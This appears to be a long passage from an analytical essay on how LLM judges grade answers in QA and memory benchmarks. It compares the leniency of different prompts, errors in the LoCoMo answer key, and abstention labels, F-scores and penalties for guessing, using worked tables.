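A long response can combine the right answer with irrelevant, doubtful or false statements, so the prompt has to specify which parts count. Under the LoCoMo prompt, which is the most lenient, the judge should accept a response "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference answer. Taken literally, this would make "Caroline has been to a support group" a correct answer to the question of when she went, even though it contains no date.

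In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound more caring and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of the original models. GPT-4o received the question, the response, the correct answer and a known incorrect answer. It had to mark the response correct if "ANY part" agreed with the correct answer, and could mark it incorrect only if it agreed with the incorrect answer or directly contradicted the correct one.

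A response can meet both conditions. For example, "Caroline went on 7 May 2023. Actually, it was 14 May" contains the correct date and then contradicts it. The prompt partly resolves such cases with an instruction to accept a verbose response that "eventually provides correct information". This covers a response that starts with the wrong date and ends with the right one, but not this example, which does the reverse.

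The "any part" rule could also favour longer responses, which have more chances to include something correct. The warm models wrote less than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, so the rule may have put them at a small disadvantage. After taking length into account, Ibrahim and colleagues still found that warmth raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points. Two of the authors also checked a sample of the judge's verdicts using the same criteria, so they could tell whether GPT-4o applied the rule as they did, but not whether the rule was too lenient.

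Haas and colleagues instead tell the judge that "only the direct answer matters". It should ignore extra information and corrections to the question, as long as nothing contradicts the reference answer. They clarified this after finding that extra information made the original judge inconsistent. One question asked who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The response correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that his term lasted until May 1950. Under the revised rule, the correct name is enough for the response to be marked correct. The revision also changed how the judge treats hedged answers, which raises the separate problem of how many labels a judge needs.

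The "any part" and "direct answer" rules often lead to the same verdict. When asked in which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born, one of the warm models answered "Oran, Algeria" and added, as a fun fact, that his family moved to France when he was six months old. This response is correct under both rules, whether or not the fun fact is true. The verdicts can differ when the correct information appears outside the direct answer. For example, if the correct date is 7 May and a system responds, "Caroline went on 14 May 2023, because she had missed the meeting on 7 May," the direct answer is wrong, but a judge using the "any part" rule might accept the mention of 7 May.

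Pham and colleagues were stricter and told their judge to give no credit to a response with "any internal inconsistency". In their example, the question is how many basketball players have scored at least 60 points in a regular-season game since 2024, and the reference answer is 8. The judge must mark a response incorrect if it gives the total as 8 but lists seven or nine players. Under the rule of Haas and colleagues, the verdict would depend on whether the judge thinks the list contradicts the total.

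LongMemEval has a special rule for facts that change over time, because older information remains in the conversation. If a user has moved from Leeds to York, a response can mention both cities as long as it gives York as the current one. PerLTQA, a benchmark about a character's personal memories, has a stricter prompt. The judge should reject a response that misses an important part of a multi-part answer, or that adds an unsupported or contradictory fact that changes the meaning. But the judge does not see the memories, so it cannot check whether they support an added fact.

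Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini with all three sets of rules. With Qwen3-Next-80B writing the answers, their memory system scored 70.06% on LoCoMo, 59.39% on LongMemEval and 54.45% on PerLTQA. The scores fall as the prompts become stricter, but the benchmarks also differ in their questions and memories, so the scores don't show how much of the drop is due to the rules. The paper's overall average of 61.30% combines three different standards of correctness.

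The judge prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of difficult academic questions, is stricter than LoCoMo's. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark, uses o3-mini to extract the answer from a response and judge it. A documentation page by UK Government BEIS, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the instructions. The judge must base its verdict on the "precise and unambiguous" correct answer, and its output begins with the "final exact answer" taken from the response. Because the judge extracts the answer first, a response is less likely to earn credit for mentioning a related topic or making a correct remark elsewhere.

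This approach suits questions with a single closed-form answer, such as the largest whole number that satisfies a condition in set theory. It is less suitable for conversations, where a reference answer such as "A shell necklace" is only one of many acceptable wordings. It also relies heavily on the reference answers being right, because a judge that strictly follows a wrong reference will reject correct answers. The paper on *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 FutureHouse article by Skarlinski and colleagues, according to whose title about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

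### One date under four prompts

The table below applies four of these prompts to invented responses. The question is "On what date did Caroline go to the support group?" and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". In this example, she went alone. "No rule" means that the prompt does not cover the case. SimpleQA Verified has a third label for questions that a system did not attempt, which the table shows as wrong. The LoCoMo column uses only the date rule, because the topic rule, taken literally, would accept all eight responses.

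| Response | LoCoMo | LongMemEval (questions about time) | Ibrahim and colleagues | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May 7th, 2023" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "The day before 8 May 2023" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "7 May 2023, with her brother" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "8 May 2023" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "07/05/2023" | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
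| "7 May" | No rule | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| "In May 2023" | No rule | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| "Yesterday" | No rule | No rule | No rule | Wrong |

Under all four prompts, the judge accepts the false detail about Caroline's brother. It has no evidence about who went with her, and the detail does not affect the date. A benchmark that uses these rules therefore measures whether a system found the date, not whether the rest of its response is true.

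None of the prompts has a rule for "07/05/2023", which means 7 May in Britain and 5 July in the United States. The same ambiguity affects 132 of the 365 dates in a year, those where the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month number. If a system always writes dates in this format, its score could depend considerably on how the judge reads them.

The prompts differ most on precision. An answer that gives the month but not the day gets credit under the "any part" rule and none under the LongMemEval or SimpleQA Verified prompts. Under the LoCoMo prompt, the result depends on how the judge interprets "time period". The question's wording also matters, since "in May 2023" would more plausibly be a complete answer under SimpleQA Verified if the question asked only "when" Caroline went.

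Evaluators can settle many of these cases before judging begins. They can ask for a specific date, month or year, as Wei and colleagues did, and tell the system under test to write the month as a word. They can give the judge the date of the conversation so that it can interpret "yesterday". They can also extend the method that Haas and colleagues used for numbers by adding the accepted alternatives to each reference answer, for example "7 May 2023 (the year is optional, but the day is required)". This takes more work for each question but leaves fewer decisions to the judge.

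## How lenient instructions let wrong answers through

The topic rule in the LoCoMo prompt accepts any response on the same topic as the reference answer. This is much broader than rules about date formats or missing units, and it removes most of the comparison the judge is supposed to make.

One LoCoMo question, which appears in *Synthius-Mem* (2026), a paper on a memory system of that name, asks what pets Melanie has. The reference answer is "Two cats and a dog." Consider three invented responses:

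- "A dog and two cats."
- "Two dogs and a cat."
- "Melanie has pets and often talks about how much she loves them."

All three satisfy the topic rule as written, but only the first means the same as the reference answer. The second contradicts it, and the third leaves out what the question asks for. A memory system that had stored nothing could write the third from the question alone and earn the point.

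In practice, a language model judge will often reject "Two dogs and a cat" even when the prompt permits it, because the answer plainly conflicts with the reference. An audit of LoCoMo measured how often judges reject such answers and how often they accept vague ones like the third.

### The LoCoMo audit

The auditors at penfieldlabs generated deliberately wrong answers that stayed close to the topic for each of the 1,540 questions. The judge, GPT-4o mini, then graded these answers with the prompts and settings used in published evaluations. Every acceptance counts as a false acceptance, so no human needs to mark the responses.

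How often the judge accepted a wrong answer depended heavily on the kind of error. With the same prompt, it caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers, which identified the right topic and missed every specific detail.

A likely reason is that a vague answer, unlike a wrong date, doesn't conflict with the reference answer. To reject it, the judge has to notice that something is missing while following a prompt to be generous. But the figures come only from the published setup, so they don't show how many vague answers GPT-4o mini would have accepted without the topic rule.

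Vague answers matter because weak memory systems tend to write them. A system may find the right conversation but not the right sentence in it, and then write something general about the topic. The auditors complain that LoCoMo rewards this failure.

They also have a commercial interest. Penfield offers a product that gives AI assistants persistent memory, so it competes with some of the systems whose scores it questions. The product's page in G2's software directory, *Penfield Memory*, lists a free trial and a Pro plan with prices on request. Penfield's scripts and full list of errors are public, so others can check the work. A separate group has found a similar number of mistakes in the answer key, which is one of Penfield's main findings.

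### Errors in the answer key

According to the audit, 99 of the 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) are wrong in ways that affect scores. In one case, the reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The car's name appears only in a search phrase that an annotator used to find a stock photo, and no memory system receives that phrase. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives a Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

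*LazyMem* (2026), a paper on another memory system, describes a human audit of 314 LoCoMo questions that found 19 wrong reference answers, or 6.1%. The mistakes were similar: wrong subjects, incorrect dates, and claims about time that the conversation did not support. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) also gives a figure of 6.4%, but takes it from an existing estimate.

The auditors conclude that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%, because it would disagree with the 99 wrong reference answers. That limit holds only if the judge rejects every response that disagrees with them. A lenient judge might correctly accept "a red sports car" when the reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB". *Synthius-Mem* reports 94.4% accuracy on LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. If that score covers the same 1,540 questions and the audit's count is right, the judge must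 have accepted at least 13 responses to questions with a wrong reference answer. Some of these could be correct responses accepted despite differing from the reference answer, and others could be wrong responses that repeat its mistake.

Lenient judging does not reliably make up for errors in the answer key. In the Saturday example, a system that works out the date correctly gives a specific date that conflicts with the reference answer, and the judge usually marks such answers wrong. Systems that are good at date arithmetic or at keeping track of speakers lose the most points this way. The 24 questions with the wrong speaker are worth 1.6 points in total, more than the lead of some top systems over their nearest rival.

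### What the 63% figure means for a comparison

The audit concludes from its test of the judge that when a judge accepts 63% of intentionally wrong answers, "score differences below that threshold ...". Taken literally, this would rule out almost every comparison on LoCoMo, since a system would need a 63-point lead to be called better.

The argument treats an error rate as if it were a margin of error. The 63% is a share of vague wrong answers, whereas a raw score is a share of all answers, most of which may be right. If the judge accepts every right response, the audit's two rates give

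raw score = right + 0.63 × vague + 0.11 × specifically wrong,

where each term is a percentage of all responses. Three invented systems show what follows:

| System | Right | Vague | Specifically wrong | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 78.5 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 69.6 |
| C | 66 | 24 | 10 | 82.2 |

All three scores are too high, by between 8 and 16 points. A and B are equally vague, and A's true lead of 10 points shrinks only to 8.9. C is 4 points less accurate than A but scores 3.7 points higher, because most of its errors are of the kind that the judge lets through. In general, the gap between two raw scores is

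0.89 × (difference in right answers) + 0.52 × (difference in vague answers).

The distortion in a comparison therefore depends on how much the systems differ in vagueness, which also limits its size. If two systems are both right 70% of the time, but one makes only vague errors and the other only specific ones, their raw scores would differ by 0.52 × 30, or about 15.5 points. At 90% accuracy, the largest possible gap is about 5 points. A 20-point lead between systems in this range must reflect a real difference in accuracy, but a lead of two or three points could come entirely from vague answers.

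These calculations use rates from answers that the auditors designed to be wrong, and ordinary errors may be easier to catch. In a check of 100 ordinary LoCoMo answers, *REMem* (2026) found that its judge accepted five of the 29 that people had marked wrong (17%).

A more direct test is to grade the same responses twice, with a lenient and a strict prompt. In *EdgeMem*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this for seven memory systems on LoCoMo, all using the same prompt to write their answers. The lenient judge used the LoCoMo prompt.

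| System | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeMem | 61.01 | 77.86 | 16.85 |
| CompassMem | 58.70 | 77.01 | 18.31 |
| CAM | 54.94 | 75.26 | 20.32 |
| MemoryOS | 47.20 | 67.73 | 20.53 |
| MemGAS | 44.05 | 61.69 | 17.64 |
| A-Mem | 39.74 | 59.35 | 19.61 |
| SeCom | 38.12 | 52.99 | 14.87 |

The lenient prompt raised scores by 15 to 21 points, but the systems stayed in the same order as under the strict judge. This is hard to reconcile with the audit's threshold, because every gap between systems in the lenient column is far below 63 points.

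Small gaps were less stable. EdgeMem's lead over CompassMem fell from 2.31 points to 0.85, or from about 36 questions to 13, while A-Mem's lead over SeCom grew from 1.62 points to 6.36. The lenient prompt therefore narrowed some gaps and widened others, and it raised some systems' scores nearly 6 points more than others'. Such uneven gains could easily change the order of systems whose scores are closer than these.

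The lenient judge accepted a net 43% of the EdgeMem responses that the strict judge had rejected. Some of these were probably vague answers that it was wrong to accept, and others were correct answers that the strict judge should have accepted. Human graders would need to mark the responses to separate the two groups and determine which judge was more accurate.

In a later post, *Proposal*, Penfield makes the narrower and easier-to-defend claim that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single LoCoMo category are statistically indistinguishable from noise. The smallest category has only 96 questions, so a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

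### Stricter prompts and the errors they add

If lenient wording lets wrong answers through, a more detailed and demanding prompt should keep them out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) provide data to test this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, excluding multiple-choice questions and those with images. Ten models, ranging from low-priced ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 to large ones such as GPT-5.5, then judged its answers against the reference answers. Each model used each of three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 60 judge designs and 36,000 verdicts.

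The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the choice of prompt barely changed this. It did change the kind of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. This share was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors gives the counts behind them:

| Prompt | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | False acceptances | False rejections | Leniency |
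|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with 4 examples | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed, with 14 examples | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The detailed prompt produced a quarter fewer false acceptances than the minimal prompt (81 fewer) but three times as many false rejections (150 more).

Leniency in this sense differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. If half of the 600 answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate would be 5.5% with the minimal prompt and about 4.2% with the detailed one. Leniency can fall even when a judge gets no better at catching wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Terra made 22 false acceptances with each prompt, yet its leniency fell from 71.0% with the minimal prompt to 28.2% with the detailed one because its false rejections rose from 9 to 56. DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 82.6% to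 28.9% although its false acceptances increased from 19 to 22. For gpt-oss-120b, the detailed prompt cut false acceptances from 16 to 4 but added 16 false rejections.

The wording of the detailed prompt may explain many of the new rejections. The judge must compare the final answer with the reference and then check the reasoning, and a single critical error makes the whole response false. The judge would therefore reject a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. This standard differs from answer equivalence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding detail. A long prompt that described only which answers count as equivalent might have produced fewer false rejections.

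The average accuracy of 96.5% should also be read with care, because the true labels came partly from the judges themselves. Where at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on a verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth, and they resolved only the remaining 47 answers by hand. The designs were unanimous on 429 answers, so they were all counted as correct there, even if they shared the same mistake. The judges were right 87.7% of the time on the other 171 answers, and 64.4% of the time on the 47 of these that were resolved by hand. The study is therefore better evidence of how the prompts differ than of how accurate the judges are.

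For a benchmark score, the balance of errors can matter more than their number. With the minimal prompt, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by 254, which raised the average raw score by 2.1 points. With the detailed prompt, the surplus was only 23, or 0.2 points, so the average score was more accurate even though the individual verdicts were less accurate. An evaluator who uses a single judge cannot rely on errors canceling out this way, because they balance only across the ten models. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra's raw score would be 2.8 points too low and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 4.9 points too high.

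Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient model under every prompt, and false acceptances made up 97.2% of its errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers from a model by the same company, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the responses. They recommend using minimal prompts, combining verdicts from two or three different models, and checking whether errors lean towards false acceptances or false rejections as well as measuring accuracy.

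### Leniency that comes from the model

Judges differ in leniency even when given the same instructions. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, measured this on a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Five inexpensive judges graded the same responses from 53 configurations, most of which were a model set to a particular reasoning level. For 528 of the problems, the judges scored each response against a list of criteria, and for the rest they compared it with a reference answer.

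To separate the strength of a model from the generosity of its judge, Patel and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + error

Here θ is the ability of the model under test, b is the difficulty of the problem, a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. The five values of γ add up to zero. The score y is on the logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the ordinary score between 0 and 1. The logit is infinite at 0 and 1, so the equation uses 0.001 and 0.999 instead.

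| Judge | Fitted leniency (γ) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.560 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.485 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.208 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.296 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.541 |

The most lenient and the strictest judge differ by an average of 1.10 in y. If every score were either 0 or 1, changing one verdict from wrong to right would raise y from −6.91 to +6.91, a jump of 13.8. An average difference of 1.10 would then correspond to about 8 changed verdicts in every 100, which fits the largest difference in raw scores that Patel and colleagues report, 8.2 percentage points. Two models from the same company, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fall on opposite sides of zero, so replacing a judge with its successor can shift a benchmark's scores.

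The rankings hardly changed when Patel and colleagues fitted the equation separately for each judge. No configuration moved more than five places between judges, and the top eight moved at most three. If one judge grades every system, most of its leniency cancels out of the comparison. Differences in leniency matter when one table combines scores from different judges. Without a correction, Gemini 3 Flash overestimates a model's ability by 0.36 on average and Claude 4.5 Haiku underestimates it by 0.35. This 0.71 difference is larger than the 0.63 gap between GPT-5.4's highest and lowest reasoning levels.

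With γ subtracted, any one of the five judges gives nearly the same ability estimates as all five together, to within three places in the ranking. A judge from outside the five would first need its own γ. The γ values are relative, so they show that Claude 4.5 Haiku is stricter than Gemini 3 Flash, but not whether all five judges are too generous.

Correcting each judge's scores by a single number works only if the judge is equally generous to every system. This seems to hold well enough on GIM, where many criteria state the exact fact or value that a response must contain. The topic rule, however, favors a particular style of answer. In the results of Cui and colleagues, the lenient prompt added 14.87 points for SeCom and 20.53 for MemoryOS, so subtracting the same constant from both scores would not remove that difference.

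### The case for lenient rules

The generous wording in the LoCoMo prompt does protect correct answers that give more detail than the reference. Asked about Melanie's pets, the system in *Synthius-Mem* answered, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." This is correct and more informative than the reference, "Two cats and a dog", but a strict judge could reject it. The three names are not in the reference, so a judge that must penalize unsupported additions cannot check them. The answer is also written in the first person, as if by Melanie, and a judge that reads it literally might count that as a mistake about whose pets they are.

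Some questions have no single right wording. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* lists LoCoMo reference answers such as "Middle-class or wealthy" and "Yes, since she collects classic children's books", and argues that such questions test reasoning more than memory. A system might answer "comfortably off" instead of "Middle-class or wealthy", or say "yes" to the other question but give a different, equally good reason. A judge that requires the reference answer's exact wording or reason would reject responses that most people would accept.

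Strictness also makes errors in the answer key more harmful. Under GIM's prompt for problems with a reference answer, the judge must not question that answer and must reject any response that doesn't match it, even one that seems more accurate. This is sensible for GIM because every problem went through two rounds of review. On LoCoMo, the same instruction would make the judge reject correct responses to most of the 99 questions with wrong reference answers.

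The LoCoMo prompt combines two separate permissions in one sentence. The first is to be generous with answers that are much longer than the reference, which allows the answer about Luna, Oliver and Bailey. The second is to accept anything on the same topic, which lets "Melanie has pets" through. An evaluator can delete the second and keep the benefits of the first. The prompt in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* makes roughly this distinction. Its judge accepts paraphrases and harmless omissions as long as the essential information is present, and rejects a response that is "too vague to be considered equivalent to the reference answer".

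The evaluator has to test whether a small judge follows such a rule. Penfield proposes generating deliberately wrong answers before a benchmark launches and requiring the judge to reject more than 95% of them. GPT-4o mini with the LoCoMo prompt would fail on both kinds of wrong answer. But a judge that rejected everything would pass, so the test also needs right answers in unexpected wording, including long ones and ones with extra details, and a minimum share of them that the judge must accept.

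## What is lost when every answer must be correct or wrong

A judge that can return only CORRECT or WRONG has to give one of those labels to every response, including refusals and half-right answers. How it labels these cases depends on the prompt or the model's own tendencies, and the score doesn't show how many there were.

### Responses that fit neither label

Wei and colleagues illustrate several such cases in SimpleQA's judging prompt with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha". The second row of the table uses a question about where the biologist David Hibbett earned his first degree, for which the reference answer is "University of Massachusetts Amherst". Some of the responses are invented.

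| Response | Problem | Where a forced label tends to push it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malia." | Incomplete list | Wrong if the prompt requires the full answer, correct if it is lenient |
| "University of Massachusetts" | Right entity, missing qualifier | Correct, because nothing conflicts with the reference answer |
| "I don't know." | Refusal | Wrong |
| "Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie." | Several guesses | Wrong under a strict prompt, correct under an "any part" rule |
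| "Malia and Sasha, who were both born in Hawaii." | Right answer beside a false statement | Correct, because the reference answer doesn't mention birthplaces |

A judge may depart from these tendencies. In the LoCoMo audit, the judge accepted vague answers far more often than answers with specific errors. A false statement is also easier to catch when it contradicts the reference answer than when it concerns something the reference doesn't cover, such as a birthplace. For example, SimpleQA's prompt tells the judge to reject "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as the names of Barack Obama's children when the reference lists only Malia and Sasha.

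Refusals almost always count as wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes four popular benchmarks because their scores cannot distinguish appropriate abstention from failure.

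When a question can't be answered, the right response is to abstain. In *A-TMA*, a paper on memory systems that track changing facts, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) let their judge accept abstentions on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, the judge had to mark an abstention wrong, even if the system had failed to retrieve the evidence. Grading an abstention therefore requires knowing whether the question is answerable.

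### SimpleQA's third label

Wei and colleagues avoid forcing refusals into the "wrong" category by giving the judge three labels:

- CORRECT means that the response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- INCORRECT means that the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- NOT_ATTEMPTED means that the response does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict it either.

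The third label, NOT_ATTEMPTED, covers more than plain refusals. If the question asks for the names of Obama's children, a response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other name should get this label. A response of just "Malia" is INCORRECT, presumably because it implies that she is the only child. A response that gives no names but says Obama has two children is NOT_ATTEMPTED, while one that says he has three is INCORRECT. A judge that only looked for "I don't know" would get some of these wrong. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each label and disagreed with their judge on only two of the 300.

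To turn three labels into one number, they use the F-score that SimpleQA Verified also reports, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. With c correct responses, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it simplifies to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

An incorrect response adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted one, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than a refusal does. The following results are percentages from the 2025 tests of SimpleQA Verified by Haas and colleagues. The "wrong" column is the share attempted minus the share correct.

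| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy over attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

For the first two models, the calculation is:

GPT-4.1: 2 × 39.8 × 40.1 / (39.8 + 40.1) ≈ 39.9

Claude Opus 4: 2 × 19.2 × 54.1 / (19.2 + 54.1) ≈ 28.3

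GPT-4.1 attempted nearly every question, and its score is barely higher than its accuracy. Claude Opus 4's score is nine points higher than its accuracy because it was right on more than half of the questions it attempted.

Claude Opus 4 gave a false answer to about one question in six, and GPT-4.1 to about three in five. With binary labels, a reader would see only their scores, 19.2% for Claude Opus 4 and 39.8% for GPT-4.1, and might conclude that Claude Opus 4 answered four questions in five falsely. The choice of measure can also change which of two models ranks higher. o4-mini beats GPT-5 Mini by 5.7 points on accuracy but loses by 1.2 on F-score, because it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

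Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative score that awards 1 point for a correct response, 0 for no attempt and −p for an incorrect one, where the evaluator chooses p. Per 100 questions, Claude Opus 4 scores 19.2 − 16.3p and GPT-4.1 scores 39.8 − 59.5p. Claude Opus 4 therefore scores higher when p is above about 0.48, and at p = 1 the scores are 2.9 and −19.7. Binary labels are not enough to calculate these scores because they record both refusals and false answers as zero.

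### Scores that reward guessing

Under binary labels, a refusal on an answerable question scores nothing and a guess may score a point, so a system gets the highest expected score by never refusing. Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects a simple safeguard against false answers, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

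With the safeguard, accuracy fell for all four models, but their scores rose when wrong answers lost a point. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions. On a benchmark with binary labels, a developer would see only the seven-percentage-point drop in accuracy and might discard the safeguard.

The F-score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wei and colleagues warn that it rewards a guess whenever a model is at least 50% sure, and the bar is usually lower still. Suppose a model is deciding whether to attempt one more question, which it has a probability q of getting right. If it declines, its score stays at 2c / (2c + 2i + n). If it attempts the question, its expected score is

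(2c + 2q) / (2c + 2i + n + 1).

On average, a guess raises the F-score, F, whenever its chance of being right, q, is greater than F/2. For Claude Opus 4, with an F-score of 28.3%, that means any guess with more than about a 14% chance of being right. If it had answered all the questions it declined and got 15% of them right, its F-score would have risen slightly, to 28.9%, while its wrong answers would have risen from 16% to 71% of all questions.

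With a fixed penalty of p for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. This threshold does not change with the model's score. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that the system can use it to decide when to abstain.

Small open models don't necessarily follow a stated threshold for when to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The number of NOT_ATTEMPTED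 labels can therefore depend heavily on how the answering prompt offers abstention, so it is comparable between systems only if they had the same prompt.

The label also doesn't show whether a refusal was justified. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from those on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained whenever it should have, but it also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained too rarely, on only 11% of the questions where it should have. To tell these failings apart, an evaluator has to include both kinds of question and mark which is which.

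### Committing to one answer

A system can also list several possible answers instead of choosing one. The original SimpleQA prompt permits hedging only if the response includes the full reference answer and nothing incorrect. A response that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's children therefore counts as INCORRECT, even though one pair is right.

Haas and colleagues changed this rule. A response may mention several candidates as long as it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", which the judge then grades. For example, "It could be Malia and Jackie, but I think it's Malia and Sasha" is correct. A response that never commits, such as the one with three pairs and no choice, is now labelled NOT_ATTEMPTED.

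The rule is meant to stop a system from earning credit by listing guesses until one is right. It penalizes an uncommitted list less than the original prompt did, because NOT_ATTEMPTED lowers the F-score less than INCORRECT does. A binary judge should mark such a list "wrong" under either version of the rule. Without a rule, the judge may accept the response because the reference answer is among the guesses.

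It can be hard to tell whether a response has committed to an answer. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, and the response names him but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too. The original prompt labels this response INCORRECT. Under the revised rule, a judge could read it as a commitment to Weghorst or as two answers.

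Haas and colleagues also found that the original judge graded indirect refusals inconsistently. One question asked how many years Burt, a character in the television series *Severance*, had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7. The response was that the series never gives an exact number but makes clear that he had been there a very long time. This could be a refusal or a false claim about the series. Haas and colleagues added examples of indirect refusals to the prompt so that the judge would label them NOT_ATTEMPTED consistently.

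### Partly correct answers

NOT_ATTEMPTED has no place for a response that makes a real attempt and gets most of the way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, add a fourth label, PARTIAL_ANSWER, for a response that is accurate but at the wrong level of detail. In their example, the reference answer is 24.8 and the response is "25". Their main score is

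100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so a partial answer earns zero, the same as a refusal. The label protects a nearly right answer from the penalty without giving it credit.

The "partial" label is hard to define, and the examples in the prompt don't apply it consistently. The judge should accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is "100 million", but should label "28.1 million" partial when the reference is 28 million. It should mark a software version of "1.5" incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", even though the prompt describes that response as correct but incomplete.

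In July 2026, Shi and colleagues reported how much a partial label affects agreement between a model judge and a human annotator. They checked 100 verdicts by Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than a small judge. Half of the responses came from LoCoMo and half from their own benchmark of changing facts. The judge labelled each response correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the annotator did the same without seeing its verdicts. Shi and colleagues then merged "partially correct" with "correct" and compared the labels again. The chance agreement in the table can be calculated from the other two figures.

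| | Three labels | Two labels after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 93% |
| Chance agreement | 34% | 54% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.699 | 0.847 |

Both columns use the same 100 verdicts, so the judge did not become more accurate between them. With three labels, the judge and the annotator disagreed on 20 responses. Thirteen of these disagreements were between "correct" and "partially correct", so merging those two labels turns them into agreements and leaves seven disagreements. Kappa rises because merging removes so many disagreements, even though chance agreement also rises.

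The improvement also depends on which labels are merged. Merging "partially correct" with "incorrect" instead would have left the 13 disagreements in place, and agreement could not have exceeded 87%. Many of the disputed responses used relative dates or named the right entity without a required qualifier. An evaluator who merges these with correct answers gives full credit despite the omission. That may be reasonable, but it makes the benchmark more lenient as well as easier to grade.

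The merged figures also don't show how a judge would perform if its prompt offered only two labels. Shi and colleagues' script put all partly correct answers in the same category, but such a judge would have to assign each one a label and might divide them differently from a human.

A third label doesn't always lower agreement this much. Moon used SimpleQA's three labels with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the model's verdicts matched carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen responses, with a kappa of 0.95. The two studies used different judges and questions, but the contrast suggests that it is easier to judge whether a system attempted an answer than whether the answer was nearly good enough.

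### Graded scales and label probabilities

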